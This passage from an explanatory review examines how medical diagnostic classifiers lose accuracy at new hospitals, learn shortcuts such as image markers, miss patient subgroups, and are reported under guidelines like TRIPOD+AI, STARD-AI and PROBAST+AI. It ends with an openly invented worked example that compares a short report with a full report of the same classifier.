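| Ridley | 86 radiology algorithms | Worse for over 80%; substantially worse for 24% |
| Suleman and colleagues | 6 CT and MRI studies | AUROC about 0.03 lower (median) |
| *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* | 16 studies with outside patients, 14 without | Sensitivity 85%, against 94%; specificity about the same |

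AUROC typically fell by 0.03 or 0.04, but the change varied widely, from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140 in the intensive care studies. The reviews also have weaknesses. Of the 84 intensive care studies, 70 used one or both of two American public databases, so the average mostly reflects transfer to or from the same few places. The fracture review compared different studies with each other, and its two intervals for sensitivity overlap slightly.

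Suleman and colleagues conclude that specificity falls most, by up to 24 percentage points, but their figures hardly support this as a general rule. Four of the six studies reported specificity both where the program was developed and elsewhere, and in two of those it rose. The 24-point loss comes from one program for detecting neck fractures, whose specificity fell from 94% to 70% on older trauma patients. The review rated that study at high risk of bias in how it selected patients.

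When a classifier scores lower at a new hospital, part of the drop may come from an overestimated score at the original hospital rather than from differences between the patients. In the radiomics comparison described earlier, the AUROC fell by about 0.09 on held-out patients from the same datasets, without any change of hospital. Developers can separate the two effects by also testing the final model on patients from the original hospital who were not used to develop it.

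Reviews of single diseases show that performance on new data is unpredictable. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a voice classifier whose AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78, a handwriting classifier whose balanced accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on languages it had not trained on, and a brain-wave classifier whose accuracy went from 99.7% to 99.9%. In *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of a rare eye cancer, three models did about as well or better on outside patients. One model's score rose from 0.864 to 0.931, possibly because tumours turned malignant at a different rate in the new group. Another kept its AUROC, but its predicted probabilities fitted the new patients poorly.

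*Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection* describes a model for diagnosing tears in the wall of the body's main artery, an emergency that doctors seldom see. The model's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.67 at another hospital and rose to 0.74 after further training on that hospital's patients. A hospital that has seen only five such tears has too few cases to retrain the model and test it.

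### When the classifier recognises the source of the image

In early 2020, few hospitals had many chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19, so developers took images of the disease from one collection and images without it from another, often an older one and sometimes one of children's X-rays. The resulting models had near-perfect scores. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021 that networks trained this way relied on features such as text in the corners of the images, and that their performance dropped sharply at other hospitals. In the same year, Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of COVID-19 models for X-rays and CT scans and judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

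A classifier may learn to recognise where images came from instead of the disease, especially for rare classes whose images come mostly from a single centre or collection. Testing at another hospital doesn't always reveal this. DeGrave and colleagues warn that such a shortcut can keep working there, for instance if staff mark their films in the same way. A more direct check is to black out the part of the image that shows the disease and test again. If the score stays well above chance, the classifier is using something else.

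Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes an experiment on 40,561 X-rays of arms, wrists and hands by a team led by the radiologist Paul Yi. The labels are markers that radiographers place on the film to show left or right or to identify themselves. The team trained one network on the original images, a second on images with the markers covered, and a third on the cut-out markers alone. The third network still distinguished abnormal from normal images with an AUROC of 0.638.

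A radiologist then inspected 500 heat maps for each network. The network trained on the original images focused on the markers in 89% of them, while the one trained with the markers covered focused on bones and other anatomy in 91%. Their AUROCs were close, at 0.844 and 0.857, so a developer who looked only at these scores would have seen nothing wrong with the first network.

Physics World also mentions a skin cancer network that had learned to rely on the ruler doctors photograph beside suspicious lesions, and collapsed lung networks that had learned to rely on the chest tube used as treatment. The chest tube is the more dangerous shortcut because patients who have one have already been diagnosed. The networks therefore did best on people who didn't need them and missed patients who had not yet been treated.

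### The sepsis model at Michigan

Epic, an American company whose records software many hospitals use, also supplies a model that warns staff about sepsis. Many hospitals had already adopted it when a University of Michigan team tested it on 38,455 stays at the university's own hospitals from 2018 and 2019. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, 2,552 of the stays (7%) involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%) and sent alerts for 18% of all stays.

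Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUROC of 0.63, against 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents and other reports involving the company. At the threshold Michigan used, sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and the positive predictive value 12%, or about seven false alarms for every true one. The negative predictive value was 95%, but patients without an alert still had a 5.4% risk of sepsis, compared with 6.6% for the average patient. The model caught only 7% of the sepsis patients whom doctors had missed.

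Part of the gap comes from how sepsis was defined. The Michigan team used criteria from American public health agencies, while Epic had used billing codes. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the university's health policy institute (IHPI), one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes alone don't capture when sepsis begins in a way that is useful to a hospital. This is a serious objection because the alert only helps if it comes before doctors act.

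Other hospitals then tested the model, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.83 from these tests. Epic released a second version in November 2022. Each hospital trains this version on its own patients, using labels that follow the expert consensus definition based on organ failure (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. This was a large improvement, but the positive predictive value was still low, there were still many alerts, and the results varied a lot between institutions. The new version also uses the drugs patients have received, so some of its accuracy could come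 from antibiotics a doctor had already ordered because they suspected sepsis.

Local training worked for sepsis because sepsis is common among hospital patients. The 38,455 Michigan stays included over 2,500 cases. A disease with a prevalence of 5 in 10,000 would have had about 19 cases.

### Patients whom the classifier misses more often

A classifier with a good average score can still work badly for one group of patients, just as it can for a rare disease. *One Size Fits None* (2025), which analysed several medical prediction tasks, argues that developers should measure performance in each group before anyone uses a model on patients.

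*Evaluate underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis bias of deep learning model* (2023) examined a model for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The model wrongly classified patients as healthy more often if they were women, under 60 or not Black. Glaucoma was less common in all three groups. For example, its rate was 2.58% among people under 60 and 9.04% among older people. The problem also occurred in combined groups, such as Black women, and tended to be worse when identities were combined.

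This can happen without any fault in training, because the prior differs between the age groups. If a scan is eight times as typical of glaucoma as of a healthy eye, an ideal model gives a 44% probability of glaucoma for a patient in the older group and 17% for one in the younger. At a threshold of 20%, only the older patient gets a referral. Both probabilities are right, but the model misses a larger share of the young people who have the disease. A lower threshold for the young would find more of these cases but also cause more false alarms in that group. Whether to lower it depends on the harm of a missed case, which may be greater for someone with 40 years of sight to lose.

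Not every gap has this explanation, and the glaucoma study concluded that balancing the groups by resampling may not always close it. In *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024), a model that reads chest X-rays showed its widest gaps between people over 80 and people aged 18 to 40, although each group had around 50,000 records. Groups in which the model missed more disease tended to have fewer false alarms, which suggests that its scores were too low or too high for those groups. A different threshold can fix that. If a group has both more missed disease and more false alarms, the model is worse at recognising disease in that group, and only better data or a better model would help.

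Training methods can also narrow the gaps between groups. Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026) describes a method by Zhang, Dunn, Naseem and Kim, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, that makes a model about equally certain of its diagnoses across groups. The method uses age, sex and similar details only during training. On skin images from HAM10000, it reduced the difference in sensitivity between groups from 0.50 to 0.26 and raised the AUROC from 0.94 to 0.97. On glaucoma images, it reduced the difference from 0.41 to 0.31, and the AUROC went from 0.71 to 0.72.

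These results are evidence against the idea that making a classifier fairer must make it less accurate, although the remaining difference of 26 percentage points is still large. Some of that difference may be noise. If eight groups each contain ten patients with the disease, and the classifier's true sensitivity is 80% in every group, the measured sensitivities of the best and worst groups will still differ by about 35 points on average. Dividing patients by age, sex and ethnicity at once produces many groups that small. Any figure for the gap should therefore be reported with the number of cases in each group, and for a rare disease there may be too few cases to estimate the gap at all.

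### Watching a classifier when cases are few

A hospital that sees six patients a year with a rare disease can hardly tell from its own records whether a classifier still works. If sensitivity is 90%, the classifier will miss about one patient every 20 months. If sensitivity falls to 60%, it will miss two or three a year. A hospital that investigates after two misses in a year would detect that fall within the year 77% of the time, but it would also have a false alarm in 11% of years when sensitivity is still 90%. Waiting for three misses cuts false alarms to under 2% of those years, but detects the fall only 46% of the time. These percentages apply only if the hospital hears about its misses, and it often won't, because a missed patient may get the right diagnosis months later somewhere else.

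Twenty hospitals that pool their counts see 30 cases in three months. They would expect three misses at 90% sensitivity and 12 at 60%. Pooling therefore shows a general decline in sensitivity within three months, although it can hide a fault at one hospital with a new scanner.

Counting alarms among healthy people can reveal a shift sooner than waiting for missed cases. In the scanner example above, a shift that lowered sensitivity from 90% to 78% would also cut the alarms per 1,000 healthy people from 50 to 16. A hospital that tests 1,000 people a month would notice this drop in the first month, even without having seen a missed case. Counting alarms doesn't reveal a change that affects only the sick, such as a new form of the disease. After every software update, the hospital can also rerun the classifier on a stored set of its known cases. This finds faults in the new version, but not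 in new equipment, because the stored images come from the old equipment.

### What people do with the advice

A classifier can pass technical tests and still change fewer decisions than its accuracy would justify. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) reports an experiment in which 372 Danish family doctors judged the risk of a urinary tract infection. An AI diagnosis convinced them less than an equally good rapid test.

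Uneven training data may make this worse. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 British lay people to decide from ten vague symptoms whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue. Participants chose a diagnosis, saw a program's advice, and could then change their answer. One program was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other was trained on data in which dengue cases greatly outnumbered the rest, so it diagnosed dengue too often. Participants judged 60 patients with each program, and each program was right about exactly half of them.

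When the advice was right and the participant's first choice was wrong, participants switched to the advice 55% of the time with the balanced program and 12% with the uneven one. When the advice was wrong and the first choice was right, they kept their choice 58% of the time with the balanced program and 75% with the uneven one. They had evidently noticed a problem with the uneven program and mostly ignored its advice, even when it was correct. Its advice still doubled the odds of choosing dengue over a cold, relative to the balanced program, and over the 60 patients participants became more likely to choose dengue even before they saw the advice. Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as the program's bias reinforcing base rate neglect, the human tendency to ignore how common a disease is.

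That interpretation is open to doubt. The instructions said dengue was very rare in Europe, but the invented patients came from data with equal numbers of all three diseases, so a participant who took the instructions seriously would often have been marked wrong. Since the uneven program's correct advice was probably mostly "dengue", rejecting it was sensible for anyone who believed the instructions. The sample was also small, and none of the decisions affected a patient.

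A similar situation is nevertheless common in medicine, where a classifier trained on artificially balanced classes and used with a 50% threshold predicts the rare disease far too often. If doctors respond as these participants did, they will learn to dismiss its alarms, including the few that are correct.

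## Reporting the results so that others can judge them

Most people who have to judge a diagnostic classifier, such as doctors, journal reviewers and hospital software buyers, see only a paper or product summary, not the classifier's data. They can spot a weakness on a rare class only if the developers report how many patients with each disease were in the training and test data, how doctors established each diagnosis, what the developers did to balance the classes, and the full table of true against predicted diagnoses, with a confidence interval for every sensitivity. Published guidelines ask for most of this, but few papers follow them closely.

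### What each guideline asks for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items to report in studies that develop or test a model for estimating the probability of a disease or a later outcome. The list replaces a 2015 version aimed mainly at regression models. Researchers, doctors, journal editors and patients agreed on the new list through two surveys and a meeting.

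STARD-AI covers studies that compare a diagnostic test with a reference standard. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) describes 18 new or modified items, which more than 240 people helped to choose. CLAIM covers studies of medical images, and Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) updated it in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*. A classifier that diagnoses diseases from scans can fall under all three guidelines.

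*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) contains 34 questions that readers can use to judge a study, 16 about how the developers built the model and 18 about how they tested it. The two sets are separate because a badly built model can still be tested fairly, and its low score is then believable.

The table gives the numbers of the items or questions that matter most for a rare class. The CLAIM numbers come from the list in *Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology*, a review that scored studies against the 2024 version of CLAIM.

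| What a reader needs to know | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI | CLAIM | PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors made the diagnosis, and whether they saw the model's inputs or output | 8a–8c | 16a–17b | 14–18 | 3.1–3.3 |
| Number of patients with the disease in each part of the data | 20a, 21 | 15b, 25 | Patient characteristics in each part | – |
| Why the sample was large enough | 10 | 22 | 21 | 4.1 (building), 4.2 (testing) |
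| How the data were split | 12a, 12c | 15b | 19, 20 | 4.5, 4.6 (testing) |
| What the developers did about imbalance | 13 | – | – | 4.4 (building), 4.4 (testing) |
| How they chose the threshold | 15 | 15c | – | – |
| True against predicted diagnoses | – | 30 | Within its failure analysis | – |
| Uncertainty of the results | 23a | 31 | Uncertainty estimates | – |
| Results for groups of patients | 23a | 23 | – | – |

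Item 21 of TRIPOD+AI is the most useful for showing that a class is small. Under it, a study should report the number of patients and cases in each analysis, including the one used to choose the settings. In the invented dataset, that means reporting 16 rare-disease patients for training and four for testing instead of "1,000 patients". The separate checklist for abstracts also includes the number of cases and confidence intervals, which matters because many people read only the abstract.

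Under item 13, developers who used a method against class imbalance should report why and how they used it, and whether they recalibrated the model afterwards. Readers using PROBAST+AI check for recalibration when they judge how the model was built, and check whether the test data kept their natural class proportions when they judge how it was tested. The 46 papers in Intharah and colleagues' audit whose models were scored on resampled data would all fail the second check.

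STARD-AI covers diagnosis in the most detail. Its items include how severe the disease was in the patients who had it, which diagnoses the other patients had, and whether the data match the mix of patients expected in use. Readers can then see, for example, whether the "healthy" group included patients with conditions easily mistaken for the disease.

### What the guidelines leave out

TRIPOD+AI describes patients "with and without the outcome", which fits a model that detects a single disease. The developers of the invented classifier could comply by reporting 100 sick people and 900 healthy ones, without disclosing that 20 of the sick had the rare disease. The guideline calls for results in key subgroups, but its examples are sociodemographic, such as age and sex. A careful team would treat each disease as a separate outcome, but the wording doesn't require this.

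STARD-AI has no item on class imbalance. In a study of several diseases, its cross tabulation (item 30) is the confusion table, which shows whether the classifier often misses a class. But the item on error analysis and algorithmic bias applies only "if undertaken", so a team that never looked for such failures has nothing to report.

One team studying a test based on sound recordings filled in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* only in part. The team listed where the paper reports the reference standard, the cross tabulation and the confidence intervals, but left the entries for the intended sample size and the error analysis blank. The funding entry is also blank, so the form may simply be unfinished, but an editor who skimmed it could miss the gaps because most of the entries are filled in.

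None of the guidelines sets a minimum number of cases. That is reasonable, because the number depends on the purpose, but a paper with four test patients can comply fully. TRIPOD+AI also doesn't call for developers who resampled their data to compare the result with ordinary training and an adjusted decision threshold, the comparison most likely to show that resampling was unnecessary. And a team that used SMOTE can truthfully report that it recalibrated its model, even if the correction didn't work.

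Reviewers who give one rating to a whole study can also miss differences in reliability between its estimates. *QUADAS-3* (Rutjes, 2026) presents a revised tool for judging diagnostic accuracy studies, in which reviewers rate each estimate separately. A reviewer could then trust a study's sensitivity estimate for the common disease and reject the one for the rare disease, which is usually the right judgment when the dataset is uneven.

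### How papers compare with the guidelines

*Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) reviews all 221 papers on segmentation, the outlining of structures in images, from the 2023 MICCAI conference. Of these, 54.8% gave no measure of how much performance varied, and one gave confidence intervals. Many reported a standard deviation, but 61.7% of those didn't explain how it was calculated. Yet 83.3% of the 221 papers claimed to outperform the best existing methods.

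The team then estimated the missing intervals for 77 papers, using the relation between average score and spread in an earlier competition, and checked the method on 56 others. The median interval was 0.03 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best method's median lead over the runner-up was 0.01. In 64.9% of the papers, the runner-up's score lay inside the winner's interval. Those leads may still be real, since two methods tested on the same images often agree, but most of the papers gave readers no way to check.

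Audits of clinical prediction models find many gaps too, but their percentages are hard to compare. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues, 2026) found that machine-learning studies reported on average 28.4% of the TRIPOD+AI items that applied to them. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a review of 28 studies of cancer patients, found an average of 60%. Part of the difference comes from scoring, because Partheniadis and colleagues counted an item only if the paper covered every element of it. Also, 50 of their 53 studies appeared in 2020 or 2021, long before the guideline. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2026) offers a common scoring system, which should make later audits easier to compare.

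Individual gaps in reporting are more informative than the averages. None of the COVID-19 studies fully reported a sample size calculation, and 39 of their 71 models lacked a sensitivity figure from testing on outside patients. In the cancer review, seven of the 28 studies covered the item on class imbalance. That figure may understate how well the studies reported, since the item applies only to those that used a method to address imbalance.

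Studies often omit calibration as well. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* covers 75 studies of patients with sepsis in intensive care. An AUROC was available from 64 of them, but only 38 reported calibration and only three had tested a model prospectively.

Reporting shows little sign of improvement. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, describes how Singh and colleagues checked abstracts from two 18-month periods against four TRIPOD+AI criteria. No abstract met all four. Fewer than one in five gave a performance estimate with a confidence interval, and that share did not rise between the periods. Later abstracts were also less likely to state the number of patients.

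### Products on the market

Subgroup reporting is no better for commercial products. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviews published validation studies of commercial radiology AI. According to Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026), the review found 545 studies of 252 products. Only 77 studies, covering 52 products, both described the patients' demographics and gave results by subgroup. For about four in five products, a hospital therefore can't look up whether the software works equally well for women and men or for old and young patients. Subgroup reporting had not become more common over time.

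Walston and colleagues also checked whether the studies of tuberculosis software had enough patients to compare the sexes, and 67% of the datasets were at risk of being too small. Suppose a dataset includes 30 women with tuberculosis and the software finds 27. Its sensitivity for women is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 97%, so it could miss about one woman in four or almost none. Each sex makes up about half the population, so a dataset too small to compare them will almost never be large enough to assess a rare subtype of a disease, let alone a rare subtype in one age group.

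### Better papers or better models

The audits described here assessed papers. None tracked a model's use in a hospital or compared well-reported models with badly reported ones on new patients, so they can't show that following a guideline makes a classifier more accurate on rare diseases. Collins and colleagues don't claim that it does. They say that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for appraising quality and doesn't prescribe how to develop a model.

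Studies can also meet most reporting criteria and still provide weak evidence. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* reviews programs that look for inflammation around dental implants. The studies it covers met 73.3% of CLAIM's criteria on average, but none tested its program on patients from elsewhere, described the patients in each part of the data, or made a study protocol available. Only one justified its sample size. The criteria they met were mostly those on aims, network design, training details and funding, which are easy to report correctly.

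Complete reporting probably helps indirectly. A team that has to write "four patients with the disease in the test set" may decide to look for more before submitting, and a reader who sees the number can discount the result. Complete reports also make errors easier to find. When Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt the preterm-birth studies, they had to guess at details the papers had left out. Of the 110 applied papers that Intharah and colleagues examined, 23 didn't report whether resampling came before the split. Complete reports would have let reviewers reject the faulty classifiers at once, though they would not have repaired them.

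### What American regulators require and publish

The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices since 2017, according to *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*. Christodoulou and colleagues note that the agency insists on confidence intervals in its recommendations, and they contrast this with the practice at MICCAI. They cite, among other documents, the federal rule on "medical image analyzers", programs that mark suspected abnormalities on scans.

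That rule is stricter about small groups than any of the reporting guidelines. The test data must contain enough cases from each important subset, such as patients who also have other diseases or images from different equipment, for the company to estimate performance in that subset with confidence intervals. The rule sets no minimum number of cases, so the FDA's reviewers decide how many are enough, and it applies only to this type of device.

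Christodoulou and colleagues also cite 2007 FDA guidance on reporting diagnostic tests. It advises companies to report percentage agreement, rather than "sensitivity" and "specificity", when they have compared their test with something other than a reference standard. Under that advice, a model judged against hospital billing codes might be reported as having 90% agreement with the codes, which is more honest than reporting 90% sensitivity.

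The FDA receives a device's full test results in the company's submission, but for most devices it publishes only a short summary, which the company usually writes. AuntMinnie's *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?* reports on a review of the summaries for 151 imaging algorithms that the FDA cleared between 2008 and 2021. Of these summaries, 64.2% mentioned validation on clinical data and 4% described the demographics of the participants. The FDA may well have seen subgroup results for many of the other algorithms. But a hospital choosing between two products can't use evidence that only the regulator has read, so it should ask each company for the confusion table and the number of cases of each disease.

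### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will add duties for "high-risk" systems, which include diagnostic software that medical device rules already require an outside body to assess. Developers must train and test these systems on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also give hospitals instructions that include the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and, where appropriate, the system's performance for the specific groups of people it is meant for.

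These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in an annex to the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for medical devices and other products that EU safety law already covers. The annex lists triage of emergency patients, so a triage program may have to comply eight months sooner than one that reads scans.

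Even then, the Act's text allows an uninformative figure. It doesn't prescribe the measure of accuracy, and its "groups" are groups of people rather than diseases. A company that declared an overall accuracy of 94.5% would arguably meet the literal requirement for the instructions, unless technical standards or the assessing body required more. The requirement for representative data is more useful, because an assessor can ask how 16 patients represent a disease.

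### One classifier, reported twice

The invented classifier makes a fair test of what reporting can reveal, because its results are already known. A paper might summarise it like this:

The classifier uses routine blood tests to distinguish healthy people from patients with either of two diseases. The developers trained and tested it on data from 1,000 patients. It was 94.5% accurate, better than earlier methods, and could help doctors diagnose both diseases early.

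A reviewer can conclude almost nothing from this summary. It omits the size of the test set, so nobody can put an interval around the 94.5%. It also omits the class sizes, so the reviewer can't know that calling everyone healthy would score 90%. Even if the reviewer learned that the test set had 200 patients, four of them with the rare disease, the classifier would have made 11 errors, which could include all four of those patients or none. The reviewer would have to answer "no information" to PROBAST+AI's questions about leakage and imbalance.

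The full version takes about a page. Details that earlier sections did not supply, such as the biopsies, are invented too.

| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Patients and purpose | Every adult whom family doctors referred to one hospital for unexplained tiredness, 2021 to 2025. The classifier should help specialists choose whom to test further. |
| Diagnosis | Biopsy for both diseases. Two pathologists read each biopsy without seeing the blood tests and disagreed on three, one of them a rare-disease case. People recorded as healthy had no biopsy, but none received either diagnosis within a year. |
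| Class sizes | Training: 720 healthy, 64 with the commoner disease, 16 with the rare one. Test: 180, 16 and 4. No patient is in both parts. |
| Sample size | All available patients. For ten blood values, the standard formula asks for at least 21 rare-disease patients even on optimistic assumptions, so 16 are too few. |
| Training | Gradient boosting on the original class proportions, without resampling or class weights. Five-fold cross-validation on the training patients chose the settings. |
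| Decision rule | The diagnosis with the highest probability, fixed before the test. |

The results follow, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| True diagnosis | Called healthy | Called commoner disease | Called rare disease | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (180) | 176 | 3 | 1 | 97.8% (94% to 99%) | 75.0% (53% to 89%) |
| Commoner disease (16) | 3 | 12 | 1 | 75.0% (51% to 90%) | 97.8% (95% to 99%) |
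| Rare disease (4) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 25.0% (5% to 70%) | 99.0% (96% to 99.7%) |

> Accuracy was 94.5% (confidence interval 90% to 97%). Labelling everyone healthy would have given 90%. Balanced accuracy was 65.9%. Of the three patients the classifier labelled with the rare disease, one had it. In a population where two people in 1,000 have the disease, only about 5% of those labelled with it would have it. The classifier missed three patients with the rare disease, all at an early stage. It found the more common disease in seven of nine women and five of seven men, but these numbers are too small to compare the sexes. With only four rare-disease patients, the developers could not compare subgroups or check whether the predicted probabilities for that disease were accurate. Nobody has tested the classifier at another hospital.

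With this information, a reviewer can reach a different conclusion about the classifier for each disease. For the more common disease, it probably finds between 50% and 90% of patients with few false alarms, which justifies a larger test. For the rare disease, there is no good evidence that it works. Even at the top of the interval, it would miss 30% of patients, so a "healthy" result can't rule the disease out. The reviewer might advise the developers to lower the threshold for the rare disease and test the classifier again on cases from other hospitals.

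The reviewer can also see that only the sick people had a biopsy, so some of the 180 "healthy" people may have an undetected early form of the rare disease. If the classifier misses early cases, as the three known misses suggest, its true sensitivity could be below 25%. Under PROBAST+AI, the failure to establish the outcome in the same way for everyone counts against the study.

A full report gives reviewers more to object to than a short report of the same classifier. An editor who rejects the full report because it lists only four patients, and accepts the short one because it has no visible flaw, rewards the team that left the numbers out. Reviewers can prevent this by treating a missing class count as severely as a small one.
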